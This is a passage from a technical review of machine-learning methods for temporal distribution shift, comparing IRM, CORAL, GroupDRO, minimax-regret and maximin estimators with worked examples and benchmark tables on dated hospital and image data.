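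Wang, Lai and Zhong (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization for Total Variation Based Invariant Risk Minimization*, address the choice of λ by starting from a variant that penalizes the absolute size of the gradient and replacing the fixed λ with a function controlled by a second set of parameters. Training adjusts those parameters to maximize the penalty and adjusts the main model to reduce the total loss. They report that this beats the fixed-weight variant in most of their experiments. One of the problems they want to overcome is insufficient diversity among training environments, but a stronger penalty cannot supply differences that are missing from the past years' data. A second version of the method infers the environments from additional information about each record, so they don't need to be labelled. That information could be a date, in which case the user would not have to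 decide in advance where one period ends and the next begins.

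## CORAL: matching feature statistics across periods

CORAL compares only the features across periods, whereas IRM compares how the features relate to the label. CORAL assumes that features whose distribution stayed the same through past changes will keep working through the next one. Means and covariances are much easier to estimate than IRM's condition, but matching them is weaker evidence that the predictions will be right.

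### From covariances to a penalty

Suppose a network turns each record into d features. For a period e with n_e records, let Z_e be the table of features with one row per record, and let μ_e be the average row, written as a column. The covariance matrix is

C_e = (Z_eᵀZ_e − n_e · μ_e μ_eᵀ) / (n_e − 1).

Its diagonal holds the variance of each feature, and the other entries measure how pairs of features vary together. For two datasets S and T, Sun and Saenko define the CORAL loss as

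‖C_S − C_T‖_F² / (4d²),

where ‖·‖_F² is the sum of the squared entries. They multiply it by a weight λ and add it to the ordinary classification loss. On its own, the penalty would be useless, because a network could bring it to zero by mapping every record to the same point. They set λ so that the two losses were about equal at the end of training.

Later versions of the CORAL penalty differ in ways that affect the choice of λ. *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (2021) notes that the DomainBed and Wilds code penalizes differences in means as well as covariances. With more than two environments, *Simple Domain Generalization Methods are Strong Baselines for Open Domain Generalization* (2023) averages the penalty over all pairs. *From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications* (2023), which tests intensive-care models across hospitals, includes the means and drops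 the factor 1/(4d²). With 100 features, dropping that factor makes the covariance penalty 40,000 times larger, so a λ that suits one version may be far too strong for another.

For m past periods, the objective becomes

minimize over Φ and w: (1/m) Σ_e R_e(w∘Φ) + λ · Σ_{e<f} ( ‖μ_e − μ_f‖² + ‖C_e − C_f‖_F² ).

Yao and colleagues use this kind of penalty, with time windows as the environments.

Suppose a laboratory replaces a machine in 2011, and the new one reads 5 units higher on two blood tests. The network does not receive the date as an input, so it can't subtract 5 from the later readings only. But the difference between the two tests is the same as before, so CORAL does not penalize a feature built on that difference. Matching works well if the illness depends on the difference, but it removes useful information if the illness depends on the level of either test.

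The network can also lower the penalty by shrinking its features. If it halves all its features and the classifier doubles its weights, the predictions don't change, but the covariance part of the penalty falls to a sixteenth and the mean part to a quarter. Sun and Saenko avoided this in their experiments by applying the penalty to the network's final outputs, which no later weights can rescale. *Wilds* applies it to the last layer of features, so the network can still lower the penalty this way.

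### Matching the past without the future

Sun and Saenko designed the method for domain adaptation, in which the model trains on labelled source data and unlabelled target data. They tested it on photographs of 31 kinds of office object from three sources, and its average accuracy on the target was 72.1%, compared with 70.1% for a network without adaptation. A hospital could use CORAL this way by matching the feature statistics of patient records collected in early 2017, before the outcomes were known, to those of the records from 2008–2016.

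A forecaster who has only the 2008–2016 records can match the past periods to one another, but not to 2017. Phung, Le and colleagues (2021), in *On Learning Domain-Invariant Representations for Transfer Learning with Multiple Sources*, prove a bound that shows the difference. Leaving out constants, it has the form

future loss ≤ average past loss + change in P(y | x) + distance from past to future features + distance among past features.

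Ordinary training reduces the average loss on past data, and matching features across past periods reduces the distance between those periods' features. Neither directly controls the change in P(y | x) or the distance between past and future features. Phung and colleagues consider the distance to future features almost impossible to address without target data.

They also prove a bound that has no term for the distance among past features, so such a guarantee does not require matching features across past periods. Unmatched features can cover a wider range, so future features might be closer to ones the model has already seen. The argument for matching is that a feature unaffected by several past changes may also be unaffected by the next one. That is plausible for another change of laboratory machine, but the bound does not guarantee it.

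### What matching leaves unchecked

Two periods can have identical features and still need different predictions. Colored MNIST, the dataset on which IRM did well, is an example. Digit shape and colour can be coded as two features with values +1 and −1. In every environment, about half the digits have each colour and about half belong to each shape class, so the means and variances match. Only the covariance between shape and colour differs, at 0.30 in one training environment and 0.40 in the other. The covariance matrix contains this entry twice, so the penalty is 2 × 0.10² = 0.02.

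To remove the CORAL penalty completely without rescaling, the network has to drop one of the two features. Shape gives the wrong label 25% of the time in training and colour only 15%, so keeping colour gives a lower classification loss. The resulting model is wrong 90% of the time in the test environment. CORAL can't detect the problem because the proportions of red and green stay the same when the relationship between colour and label changes.

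Matching can create a conflict between periods where none existed. In *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019) construct an example with one input. In the source, the input is spread evenly between −1 and 0, and the label is 1 above −0.5. In the target, it is spread evenly between 1 and 2, and the label is 1 below 1.5. A rule that predicts 1 between −0.5 and 1.5, and 0 elsewhere, is always right in both.

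Adding 1 to every source input and subtracting 1 from every target input makes both sets fill the range from 0 to 1, so they match perfectly. But label 1 now belongs to the upper half in the source and the lower half in the target. At every point, any classifier is right in one dataset and wrong in the other, so its two error rates sum to 100%. Matching has turned the original covariate shift into concept drift in the features.

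Labels from past periods offer some protection. If both datasets came from the past, a transformation that matched their feature statistics but harmed classification would raise the classification loss, and training would avoid it. If one dataset comes from the future, it has no labels, so the loss cannot reveal errors there. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) makes the related point that lost information may matter more in the target than in the source. For example, a hospital may need a feature in 2017 that seemed dispensable in 2008–2016.

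### A condition that becomes more common

Label shift causes trouble for CORAL even when the features are excellent. Suppose a condition rises from 10% to 30% of patients between two periods, and the features have exactly the same distribution in both. Any classifier that uses only these features flags the same share of patients, q, in both periods. Its error rate is at least the gap between the share it flags and the share who are ill, so

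error in period 1 + error in period 2 ≥ |q − 10%| + |q − 30%| ≥ 20 percentage points.

In the best case, the classifier might flag 20% of patients in both periods. Per 100 patients, it would raise 10 false alarms in the first period and miss 10 cases in the second. Exact matching would rule out even a perfect blood test, because the share of patients testing positive would change from 10% to 30%.

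Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, prove this result for two groups of people, and the same proof works for two periods. At least one period must have an error rate of 10% or more. When the match is partial, the minimum sum of the two error rates falls by at most the total variation distance between the feature distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) includes this distance in its version of the bound.

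Zhao and colleagues had earlier proved a more general-looking bound for domain adaptation:

ε_S + ε_T ≥ ½ · (d_JS(Y_S, Y_T) − d_JS(Z_S, Z_T))².

Here ε_S and ε_T are the source and target error rates, Y is the label, and Z is the feature vector. The Jensen–Shannon distance d_JS runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. The bound applies when the label distributions differ between source and target by at least as much as the feature distributions. It also covers methods that use a different feature extractor for each dataset, so a separate correction for each period would not avoid the trade-off.

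For a rise from 10% to 30% with identical features, this formula gives a minimum of 2.3 percentage points, while the direct argument gives 20. In the example with one input, the formula gives zero although the errors sum to 100%, so a low value does not mean that the errors are small.

Zhao and colleagues also trained networks to transfer digit recognition between datasets with different label frequencies. They used adversarial training, in which a second network learns to distinguish source features from target features and the main network learns to produce features that make this harder. Target accuracy rose within the first ten iterations, then gradually fell, while source accuracy kept improving. This fits the theory, but the relation between features and labels may also have differed between the datasets.

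The bound has three limits in practice:

- **Small shifts cost little.** For the rise in long stays in the Boston cohort, the two error rates would have to sum to at least 5.4 points. For death within a week, the minimum is 0.2 points.
- **Ranking can survive.** If the patients who are ill have the highest scores in both periods, AUROC is 1 in both, even with identical score distributions. The errors come from using the same cut-off for 10% and 30% prevalence.
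- **CORAL does not match whole distributions.** *Correlation Alignment for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2016) lists this as a limitation, but here it can help. Two periods can have the same feature mean and variance while different shares of patients lie above the cut-off.

Label shift is nonetheless common in timestamped data. Yao and colleagues found that label frequencies changed over time in every classification dataset in their benchmark.

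### Matching within each label

An alternative is to match features across periods separately for ill and healthy patients. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) proposes this kind of matching for cases where label frequencies differ. This is easier with past periods than in domain adaptation, because the past outcomes are known. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), the paper that introduced DomainBed, includes an adversarial method that does this.

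The perfect blood test passes this check because it is positive for every ill patient and negative for every healthy one in both periods. The cough from the earlier pneumonia example also passes, because its frequency within each group doesn't change. But as pneumonia spreads, the overall share of patients with a cough rises from 10.1% to 13.5%, so ordinary CORAL would penalize cough as a feature. IRM would reject it too, because a cough becomes stronger evidence of pneumonia.

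A model that passes the within-label check can therefore still give the wrong risks when prevalence changes. If the hospital can estimate the new prevalence, it can correct the risks.

Applying both kinds of matching at once is a bad idea. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) shows that, when label frequencies differ, features that match both overall and within each label carry no information about the label. The reason is simple. Let P_1 and P_0 be the feature distributions of ill and healthy patients, the same in both periods. If prevalence rises from 10% to 30%, an overall match requires

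0.1·P_1 + 0.9·P_0 = 0.3·P_1 + 0.7·P_0,

which is true only if P_1 = P_0. Ill and healthy patients would then look exactly alike to the classifier.

### When a few environments are enough

Chen and colleagues provide the strongest theoretical support for matching. Their algorithm, iterative feature matching, also works within each label. They start from the Gaussian model that Rosenfeld and colleagues used to study IRM, and add a random term, drawn independently for each environment, to the covariance matrix of the spurious features.

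The algorithm works in rounds:

1. Take a batch of environments that no earlier round has used.
2. Find the largest set of perpendicular directions in which the features' covariances, given the label, match across the batch.
3. Discard everything outside those directions, and repeat until only as many remain as there are invariant features.
4. Train an ordinary classifier on what is left.

Matching covariances is useful here because it supplies many equations. Keeping k of d spurious directions means choosing roughly k·d numbers, and each environment imposes roughly k² equations on them. With E environments, only about d/E spurious directions can remain. A small batch of environments can therefore halve their number, and removing 1,000 spurious features takes about ten rounds, so the total number of environments needed grows with the logarithm of d.

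ERM and IRM both fail in this model when there are d or fewer environments. For ERM, Chen and colleagues construct cases in which any linear classifier with high enough training accuracy is wrong at least half the time once the spurious averages change sign. They also show that a feature built entirely from spurious inputs can satisfy IRM's condition.

In a simulation with 3 invariant and 32 spurious features, iterative feature matching did best for a given number of environments, and CORAL also beat ERM and IRM. This version of CORAL matched features within each label, so the result does not support matching them without regard to label. Unlike CORAL, iterative feature matching keeps its directions at a fixed length, so it cannot reduce the mismatch just by rescaling features.

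A sequence of years would meet some of the assumptions better than others. The proof assumes equal numbers of ill and healthy patients, but Chen and colleagues say it extends easily to other proportions. The assumption of unlimited data is harder to meet. Yao and colleagues' version of the Boston data has 76,066 admissions for 2008–2010, but 1,000 diagnosis codes have about 500,000 distinct variances and covariances, many involving rare codes. The proof also assumes that the invariant features keep the same distribution given the label, and a more sensitive troponin test would violate this assumption.

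Independent variation is the hardest assumption to defend for consecutive years, and steady drift causes the same problem here as it does for IRM. Suppose that each year the variance of an old diagnosis code, given the label, falls by the same amount as the variance of its replacement rises. If the two codes are independent given the label, the variance of their sum stays constant, so the algorithm can keep the sum, and later rounds would not discard it.

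There may also be too few periods. The proof uses three environments for the final round alone, and the Boston study had only three for all its training. Many unrelated changes, such as a new coding system one year and a new laboratory supplier another, would fit the assumptions better than steady drift, but a hospital would need data covering many years to have enough of them.

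## GroupDRO: training for the worst past period

GroupDRO minimizes the loss in the worst past period, which makes sense if the future will be no harder than the hardest past period. Unlike IRM and CORAL, it does not need anything to have stayed the same through past changes.

### The objective and what it guarantees

Write R_g(θ) for the average loss in period g of a model with parameters θ. Sagawa and colleagues define the objective as

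minimize over θ: max_g R_g(θ).

Now suppose that the future is a mixture of past periods, with a share q_g of its records coming from period g. The model's future loss is then

Σ_g q_g · R_g(θ) ≤ max_g R_g(θ),

because an average cannot exceed its largest term. A model with a loss of at most 0.4 in every past period has a loss of at most 0.4 on every mixture of them. Each period also counts as a mixture (with all the weight on itself), so minimizing the loss in the worst period and minimizing it on the worst mixture are the same problem.

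Label shift does produce mixtures. If the prevalence of pneumonia was 0.1% in one period and 5% in another, a mixture of the two can have any prevalence in between, so the guarantee covers a future prevalence of 3% but not 8%. The groups don't have to be periods. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) groups patients by which combination of tests they had, since the mix may change with clinical practice. GroupDRO suits this case well as long as doctors keep choosing among the same combinations and the distribution of patients within each group stays the same.

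For a distribution that is not a mixture of the training groups, the inequality gives no bound at all.

### How the training works

The algorithm adjusts the model and a set of period weights in turn:

1. Give each of the m periods the weight q_g = 1/m.
2. Pick a period at random and draw a record from it.
3. Multiply that period's weight by exp(η · loss), where η is a small step size, then rescale all the weights so that they sum to 1.
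4. Change θ to reduce the loss on that record, by a step proportional to the period's weight.
5. Repeat from step 2.

Suppose three periods have losses of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8, and η is 0.1. If the losses stayed fixed, the third period's weight would rise from 33% to 40% after ten draws from each period, and to 69% after fifty. In practice, the third period's loss falls as the model adapts, and another period may become the worst. An earlier algorithm trained only on the group with the highest loss at each step, which Sagawa and colleagues found unstable in some settings. Their version's training time differs from that of ordinary training by less than 5%.

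For convex losses, where every local minimum is also a global one, the expected gap between GroupDRO's worst-case loss and the best possible one has a proven upper bound that shrinks in proportion to 1/√T after T steps. The bound also grows at least in proportion to the number of groups, so dividing the same years into 12 periods instead of 3 takes at least 16 times as many steps for the same guarantee. The proof does not cover neural networks, because their losses are not convex.

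If the loss is convex, then under mild conditions the GroupDRO solution is also the solution of ordinary training with some fixed weight on each past period. In this case, GroupDRO is a way of choosing those weights.

### Why the model must not fit everything

A network that fits every training record has a training loss near zero in every period, so it is close to optimal for both ERM and GroupDRO, even if it does badly on new records.

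Sagawa and colleagues demonstrated this by training models to tell blond hair from dark in celebrity photographs. They made four groups from hair colour and gender, and the smallest, blond men, had 1,387 of the 162,770 training pictures. With standard settings, both methods fitted the training set almost perfectly, and both had 41.1% test accuracy in their worst group. They then raised the penalty on large network weights a thousandfold, so that neither model could fit the whole training set. GroupDRO's worst-group accuracy rose to 86.7%, while ERM's fell to 37.8%, because optimising for the average lowered ERM's accuracy on the rare group. GroupDRO's average accuracy was 93.5%, compared with 95.8% for ERM. Stopping training early worked about as well as the larger penalty.

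Small groups can still have a larger gap between training and test loss. A correction therefore adds C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the number of records in the group and C is a setting to tune. With C = 2, a full year of 10,000 records gets an extra 0.02 and a recent quarter of 2,500 records gets an extra 0.04, so training puts more weight on the quarter. On a set of bird photographs, the correction raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%.

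These gains are a poor guide to how GroupDRO performs when the groups are periods. The groups combined the label with an attribute that the researchers already knew to be misleading, so one group consisted entirely of the exceptions. If the photographs had been divided by year instead, and blond men made up under 1% of each year's pictures, typical pictures would dominate the loss in every year. GroupDRO would then do no more than ERM to make the model learn the exceptions. Dividing by date helps only if the misleading relation was noticeably weaker in some past period. Yao and colleagues used time windows as groups and found no substantial gain over ERM.

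*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out that GroupDRO needs a group label for every training and validation record. Dates remove this practical obstacle because they can serve as the labels.

Some disappointing GroupDRO results may come from the neural networks rather than the worst-case objective. In *Maximum Risk Minimization with Random Forests*, Freni, Fries and colleagues (2025) simulated three environments and compared several methods with the exact worst-case solution. A GroupDRO network had an integrated squared error of 11.88, worse than the 6.97 of an ordinary random forest (an average of many decision trees) that ignored the environments. A random forest trained for the same worst-case objective as GroupDRO had an error of 2.25.

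### Three periods with a changing coefficient

A small example shows what GroupDRO does under drift. Let y = b·x + noise, where x has mean 0 and variance 1, and the noise has the same variance in every period. The coefficient b was 1, 1.2 and 2 in three periods of equal size. In a given period, a model that predicts β·x has a mean squared error of (β − b)² plus the noise variance. The first term is the excess error, which a better coefficient would remove.

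ERM minimizes the average of the three errors, which gives the mean coefficient, 1.4. GroupDRO minimizes the largest error. That error depends only on the two extreme coefficients, so GroupDRO gives their midpoint, 1.5. Training on the latest period alone gives 2.

| Training | Chosen β | Largest past excess error | Excess error if b becomes 3 | Excess error if b returns to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
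| ERM | 1.4 | 0.36 | 2.56 | 0.16 |
| GroupDRO | 1.5 | 0.25 | 2.25 | 0.25 |
| Latest period only | 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

If the coefficient keeps rising to 3, GroupDRO's excess error is nine times its past maximum. Its small lead over ERM depends on the particular past coefficients. If they had been 1, 1.5 and 2, both methods would have chosen 1.5. If they had been 1, 1.8 and 2, ERM would have chosen 1.6 and done better than GroupDRO at 3, with an excess error of 1.96 compared with 2.25. No weighting of the three periods can give a coefficient above 2, so if the trend continues, the best available choice is to put all the weight on the latest period. Weighting recent periods more heavily without dropping the rest gives a coefficient between ERM's and the latest one.

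Training on the latest period alone works poorly when past conditions recur. If the next coefficient is equally likely to be any of the three past ones, the expected excess error is 0.19 for ERM, 0.20 for GroupDRO and 0.55 for training on the latest period alone. GroupDRO's average error is about 0.01 higher than ERM's, but its largest error is 0.25 rather than 0.36. That may be preferable for a hospital where one very bad winter does more harm than several slightly worse ones. Training on the latest period alone beats GroupDRO only if the next coefficient is above 1.75, so the choice between them depends on whether the change is likely to continue or reverse.

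Data with a coefficient of 1.5 is not a mixture of past periods with coefficients 1 and 2. Such a mixture contains two overlapping patterns, so its records scatter more widely around their average than data with a single coefficient of 1.5. According to Freni and colleagues, the guarantee still extends to such in-between relations for squared error if the distribution of the inputs and the noise variance stay the same. If the future is noisier than the past, the loss can exceed the bound even when the coefficient lies well within its past range.

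### When one period is merely noisier

GroupDRO compares raw losses, which may include noise that no model can predict. Suppose careless record-keeping adds 1 to the noise variance in the first of the three periods. That period's loss is now (β − 1)² + 1 plus the original noise, and GroupDRO's estimate of β moves from 1.5 to 1, the first period's own coefficient. If the extra noise is in the last period instead, the estimate moves to 2. ERM's estimate stays at 1.4 in both cases. Whether GroupDRO favors old or new data then depends on which period had the worst records, but bad records are no reason to expect that period's relation to return.

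Changes in prevalence can have the same effect. The rise in long stays that is a problem for REx would also tend to make GroupDRO give more weight to the later period, even if the model already used its inputs as well as possible.

Freni and colleagues note that when one period dominates, the objective also leaves predictions undetermined for records unlike any in that period, as long as those predictions don't make another period the worst. For example, if a new diagnosis code appears only in the latest period while an older, noisier period has the highest loss, GroupDRO does little to make the model learn what the new code means.

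Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, propose to subtract the unavoidable part of the loss. They define the regret in period g as

Regret_g(θ) = R_g(θ) − min over θ′ of R_g(θ′),

and minimize the largest regret. In the example, this gives β = 1.5 whichever period is noisier.

In their own, simpler illustration, one source always produces 0.1 and the other produces 0 or 1 with equal probability. The task is to choose either 0.3 or 0.6 as the estimate for both sources, under squared error. The largest loss is 0.29 for 0.3 and 0.26 for 0.6, both on the second source, so the worst-case rule picks 0.6. But most of that loss is unavoidable. Measured against the better of the two estimates for each source, the largest regret is only 0.03 for 0.3, compared with 0.21 for 0.6, which is a very poor estimate for the first source.

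Using regret instead of raw loss doesn't extend the guarantee beyond past periods. Freni and colleagues prove that the largest regret over all mixtures of the training environments equals the largest regret in any single one, just as for raw loss. The method also connects GroupDRO with IRM. Agarwal and Zhang observe that IRM can be read as minimizing the pooled loss while keeping the regret in every environment below a threshold.

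Practitioners have to estimate the best achievable loss in each period, usually by training a separate model on that period. The estimate is poor when a period has few records. A large network can also bring its training loss close to zero in every period, and subtracting that from the period's loss would change little, so the estimate should come from held-out records.

Minimizing regret can also be the wrong goal. In another example by Agarwal and Zhang, model A has losses of 0.5 and 0.9 in two periods, model B has a loss just above 0.5 in the first and 0.4 in the second, and model C has losses of 0 and 1. Because C sets the best achievable loss in the first period at 0, the largest regret is 0.5 for A and slightly more for B. Minimax regret therefore selects A, even though A's loss is barely lower than B's in the first period and 0.5 higher in the second. GroupDRO selects B, which is clearly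 the better choice for most purposes. *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization* (2026) makes the more general point that a regret-optimal decision may protect less against the worst case than one that takes the forecast as correct. Regret is worth using when periods differ mainly in noise, but a hospital that cares about total errors should also check the raw losses.

### The maximin effect

Statisticians have a close counterpart for linear regression. Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2015), in *Maximin effects in inhomogeneous large-scale data*, measure a model by how much better it does than always predicting zero, with the label centred so that its mean is zero. With one input of variance 1, the explained variance is

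V(β; b) = b² − (β − b)² = 2βb − β².

The maximin effect is the β that maximizes the smallest explained variance across the periods. The noise is the same for both predictors, so it cancels, as it does with regret.

In the three-period example, the maximin effect is 1. It explains a variance of at least 1 in every past period, whereas GroupDRO's 1.5 explains only 0.75 in the first. In general, the maximin effect is the weighted average of the periods' coefficients that is closest to zero. In this example, the possible averages are all the values from 1 to 2. With several inputs, the inputs' covariances determine which average is closest. *Statistical Inference for Maximin Effects* (2020) points out that the maximin effect therefore changes with the population in which the model will be used, even if the past coefficients stay the same.

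The maximin effect is a cautious choice. If b rises to 3, its excess error is 4, the worst of any method considered here. But it does at least as well as predicting zero if the future b is 0.5 or higher, while GroupDRO's choice does worse than predicting zero below 0.75, and the latest period's coefficient does worse below 1. The maximin effect is most useful when the main risk is that a relation will weaken.

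With a single input, the maximin effect is zero if the coefficient was positive in one period and negative in another, because the range then includes zero. Meinshausen and Bühlmann give an example with two independent inputs. The first always has a coefficient of 1, while the second's varies evenly between −4 and 6. Pooled regression gives both inputs a coefficient of 1, and its explained variance falls to −8 when the second coefficient is −4. The maximin effect keeps the first input and drops the second, so its explained variance is 1 whatever the second coefficient is. This result is close to what one would want from IRM, but it doesn't involve searching for causes.

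They also used the method to predict the next minute's change in the euro–dollar exchange rate from the previous five minutes of returns on twelve financial instruments. They trained on two-thirds of a ten-year series, dividing that portion into three equal blocks of consecutive observations. Ordinary least squares fitted the start of the training period very well, then got worse, and did much worse on the later test data. The maximin estimator performed more evenly in training and about equally well on the test data. This is encouraging because the test data came after the training data, but it is a single price series, and the researchers call their choice of blocks rather arbitrary.

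In *Invariant Subspace Decomposition*, Lazzaretto, Peters and Pfister (2024) simulated ten inputs whose effects had a constant part and a changing part. After the training period, the changing part took values outside its historical range. Their method, which estimates only the constant part, explained less variance than least squares or the maximin effect on the historical data, but more than either after the shift. The maximin effect had kept some of the changing part because that part had been useful in every past period. The simulation includes a constant part by design, but real records may not have one.

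### A repeated game against the future

GroupDRO plans for one future period chosen by an opponent who wants the model to fail. Real drift has no such opponent, and most organizations can retrain. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2021), in *An Online Learning Approach to Interpolation and Extrapolation in Domain Generalization*, therefore study a game with many rounds. In each round, the player chooses a model, the opponent chooses a mixture of a fixed set of environments, and the player incurs the model's loss on that mixture. The player then sees the mixture and may change the model. After T rounds, the player's regret is

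(total loss of the models used) − (total loss of the best single model in hindsight).

This regret differs from Agarwal and Zhang's because it is measured against one fixed model for all rounds instead of the best model for each environment.

The main theorem applies to strongly convex losses, which curve upward by at least some minimum amount in every direction. Squared error in a linear regression without redundant inputs is one example. For these losses, no method can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than log T, provided the environments differ enough that the opponent can always choose one the current model does not already fit best. ERM achieves this rate if it is retrained after each round on all the environments so far. It is therefore minimax-optimal in the sense that no other method can improve on its regret against the worst sequence of mixtures by more than a constant factor.

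The result depends on four conditions:

- The loss is strongly convex, which rules out neural networks.
- Every round is a mixture of the same fixed environments.
- The player retrains after every round, so a model that a hospital installs once and leaves alone gets no such guarantee.
- The standard of comparison is a fixed model, which may itself be poor under drift.

The three-period example shows how much the last condition matters. Suppose b goes 1, 1.2, 2, 3 and a forecaster retrains after each period. ERM on all past data gives excess errors of 0.04, 0.81 and 2.56 in the last three periods, a total of 3.41. Using only the latest period gives 0.04, 0.64 and 1, a total of 1.68. If b instead alternates between 1 and 2, using the latest period gives an excess error of 1 every time, while ERM's estimate settles near 1.5, with an excess error of 0.25. A minimax-optimal method protects against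 sequences like the second but can still lose badly on the first. This doesn't contradict GroupDRO's guarantee, because GroupDRO is still the best choice for a single round against the worst mixture.

Rosenfeld and colleagues also let the opponent extrapolate, using the same idea as REx. The weights on the environments still sum to 1, but some may be negative, down to a limit of −α. In the example, a weight of 2 on the last period and −1 on the first gives

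2(β − 2)² − (β − 1)² = (β − 3)² − 2,

which is lowest at β = 3, so the next step of the trend becomes a possible move. The game also becomes much harder. If the opponent can react to each choice, no algorithm can guarantee that the average regret per round falls to zero. If the opponent has to fix the whole sequence in advance, guaranteeing this is still NP-hard, meaning that no efficient method exists unless P = NP. Setting computing time aside, the best achievable regret grows as √T, and a version of ERM with added random noise attains it.

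Since ERM is optimal in both games and yet often fails in practice, Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude that reweighting past environments may be the wrong model of how new ones arise. For dated records, a better model would have to use the order of the periods, because if an opponent can choose any mixture in any round, last year is no more informative than the first year on record.

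## Turning dated data into environments and choosing the penalty

IRM, CORAL and GroupDRO all need data grouped into environments, but dated records come only with dates. A forecaster has to decide where to divide the records into periods and how strongly to penalize differences between periods. These choices can matter as much as the choice of objective, and the forecaster has to make them without future data.

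### Sliding windows

Yao and colleagues build environments by sliding a window of L consecutive timestamps along the training data, one timestamp at a time. The records inside the window at each position form one environment, so T timestamps give T − L + 1 overlapping environments. For example, seven years of data and a three-year window give five environments: years 1–3, 2–4, 3–5, 4–6 and 5–7. (The count is four in the paper's illustration of this case.) Training draws equally from every window, regardless of how many records each contains.

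Overlapping windows give some years more weight than others. In this example, years 3, 4 and 5 each appear in three windows, and the first and last years appear in only one. If all years have equally many records, the last year supplies 1 in 15 of the training records drawn, compared with 1 in 7 under ordinary pooling. The overlap therefore roughly halves the weight of the last year, which is the best guide to the next one under steady drift.

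Longer windows also shrink the differences between environments. If the share of patients on some drug rises by 2 points a year, the first and last years differ by 12 points, but the first and last three-year windows differ by only 8. GroupDRO's guarantee also gets weaker, because it covers mixtures of windows rather than of single years. One very bad year makes up only a third of any window that contains it. But each window has three times as many records as a single year, so its averages are less noisy.

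Yao and colleagues compared overlapping windows with separate ones and with the original methods, which do not use windows. The table shows four of their six tasks: predicting gender from yearbook portraits, land use from satellite images, death in hospital from the Boston records, and a scientific preprint's subject from its title. Scores are averages on later data (AUROC × 100 for death, accuracy in percent for the rest), with the standard deviation over three training runs in brackets.

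| Task | Method | Original | Overlapping windows | Separate windows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portraits | GroupDRO | 76.2 (1.6) | 77.1 (1.7) | 76.9 (1.9) |
| | CORAL | 76.3 (1.8) | 77.5 (2.2) | 76.0 (0.6) |
| | IRM | 77.1 (2.1) | 80.5 (3.5) | 77.2 (2.3) |
| Satellite images | GroupDRO | 42.5 (0.4) | 43.9 (0.6) | 48.7 (0.6) |
| | CORAL | 49.0 (0.2) | 49.4 (0.4) | 49.9 (0.6) |
| | IRM | 45.3 (1.0) | 45.0 (1.2) | 49.7 (0.4) |
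| Death in hospital | GroupDRO | 74.9 (3.2) | 76.9 (4.7) | 72.8 (10.7) |
| | CORAL | 76.8 (2.7) | 78.0 (2.6) | 71.6 (11.7) |
| | IRM | 76.3 (5.9) | 76.2 (6.3) | 73.1 (10.0) |
| Preprint subjects | GroupDRO | 37.4 (1.1) | 39.1 (0.5) | 36.1 (1.4) |
| | CORAL | 40.8 (1.2) | 42.3 (0.6) | 42.1 (0.7) |
| | IRM | 35.1 (0.6) | 35.8 (0.9) | 38.9 (0.4) |

With overlapping windows, GroupDRO did better than its original version on all six tasks, CORAL on five and IRM on two. The average gains were 1.2 points for GroupDRO, 0.7 for CORAL and 0.1 for IRM. Yao and colleagues conclude that the adaptation works, which is fair for GroupDRO, but there is little sign that it helps IRM. Only 5 of the 13 improvements are larger than the standard deviations of both versions.

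Overlapping windows beat separate ones in 14 of 18 comparisons. The clearest exception is the satellite images, where GroupDRO and IRM each scored almost 5 points higher with separate windows, though both stayed below ERM's 54.1%. On hospital deaths, the large advantage of overlapping windows could be due to chance, because the results with separate windows vary so much between runs.

The best window length also depends on the task. On the portraits, shortening the window from five years to two lowered GroupDRO's accuracy from 77.1% (1.7) to 73.4% (2.3) and IRM's from 80.5% (3.5) to 79.5% (2.7), and barely changed CORAL's. On the satellite images, shortening it from three years to two raised IRM's accuracy from 45.0% (1.2) to 48.5% (0.1) and GroupDRO's from 43.9% (0.6) to 45.2% (0.8). All these scores come from the future test data. Yao and colleagues kept overlapping windows because they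 scored better overall, but a forecaster could not choose that way because the future data would not yet be available.

The listed window settings do not always fit the formula. Forty training years of portraits with a five-year window should give 36 environments, but the listed number is 10. The Boston data have only two training timestamps, 2008–2010 and 2011–2013, so it is unclear what a window of three timestamps contains.

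### Shuffled and reversed years

When the environments are years or windows that don't overlap, none of the three objectives depends on their order. IRM sums its penalty over environments, CORAL sums its penalty over pairs of environments, and GroupDRO takes the maximum loss over environments. Shuffling the order of the periods therefore gives the same model, apart from random variation in training, so none of the three methods can use a trend.

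With overlapping windows, the order of the years has some effect because it determines which years share a window. But reversing that order produces the same windows, so the methods still cannot distinguish a rise from a fall. Cai and Ye (2025), in *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift*, criticize Wild-Time for this kind of conversion, which they say neglects the continuity of time.

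### Why more environments can hurt

Splitting the data into shorter periods preserves more information about when something changed and provides the many environments that IRM's theory calls for, but it leaves fewer records in each environment. In *Continuous Invariance Learning*, Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2023) worked out how this hurts REx, the relative of IRM that penalizes differences in loss between environments.

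The choice is between an invariant feature, whose expected loss is the same in every environment, and a spurious one, whose expected loss has variance τ² across environments. The n records are split equally among m environments. Within an environment, the loss on single records has variance σ².

The penalty is the sum of the squared deviations of the environments' losses from their mean. With unlimited data, it would be zero for the invariant feature and about m·τ² for the spurious one. This difference is the signal, and it grows linearly with m.

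With limited data, each environment's loss is an average over n/m records, so its sampling error has variance σ²/(n/m) = m·σ²/n. Adding this up over m environments gives

m × m·σ²/n = m²·σ²/n.

The noise grows with the square of m because a larger m means more terms and more noise in each one. Averaging the terms instead of summing them divides both signal and noise by m, so their ratio stays the same.

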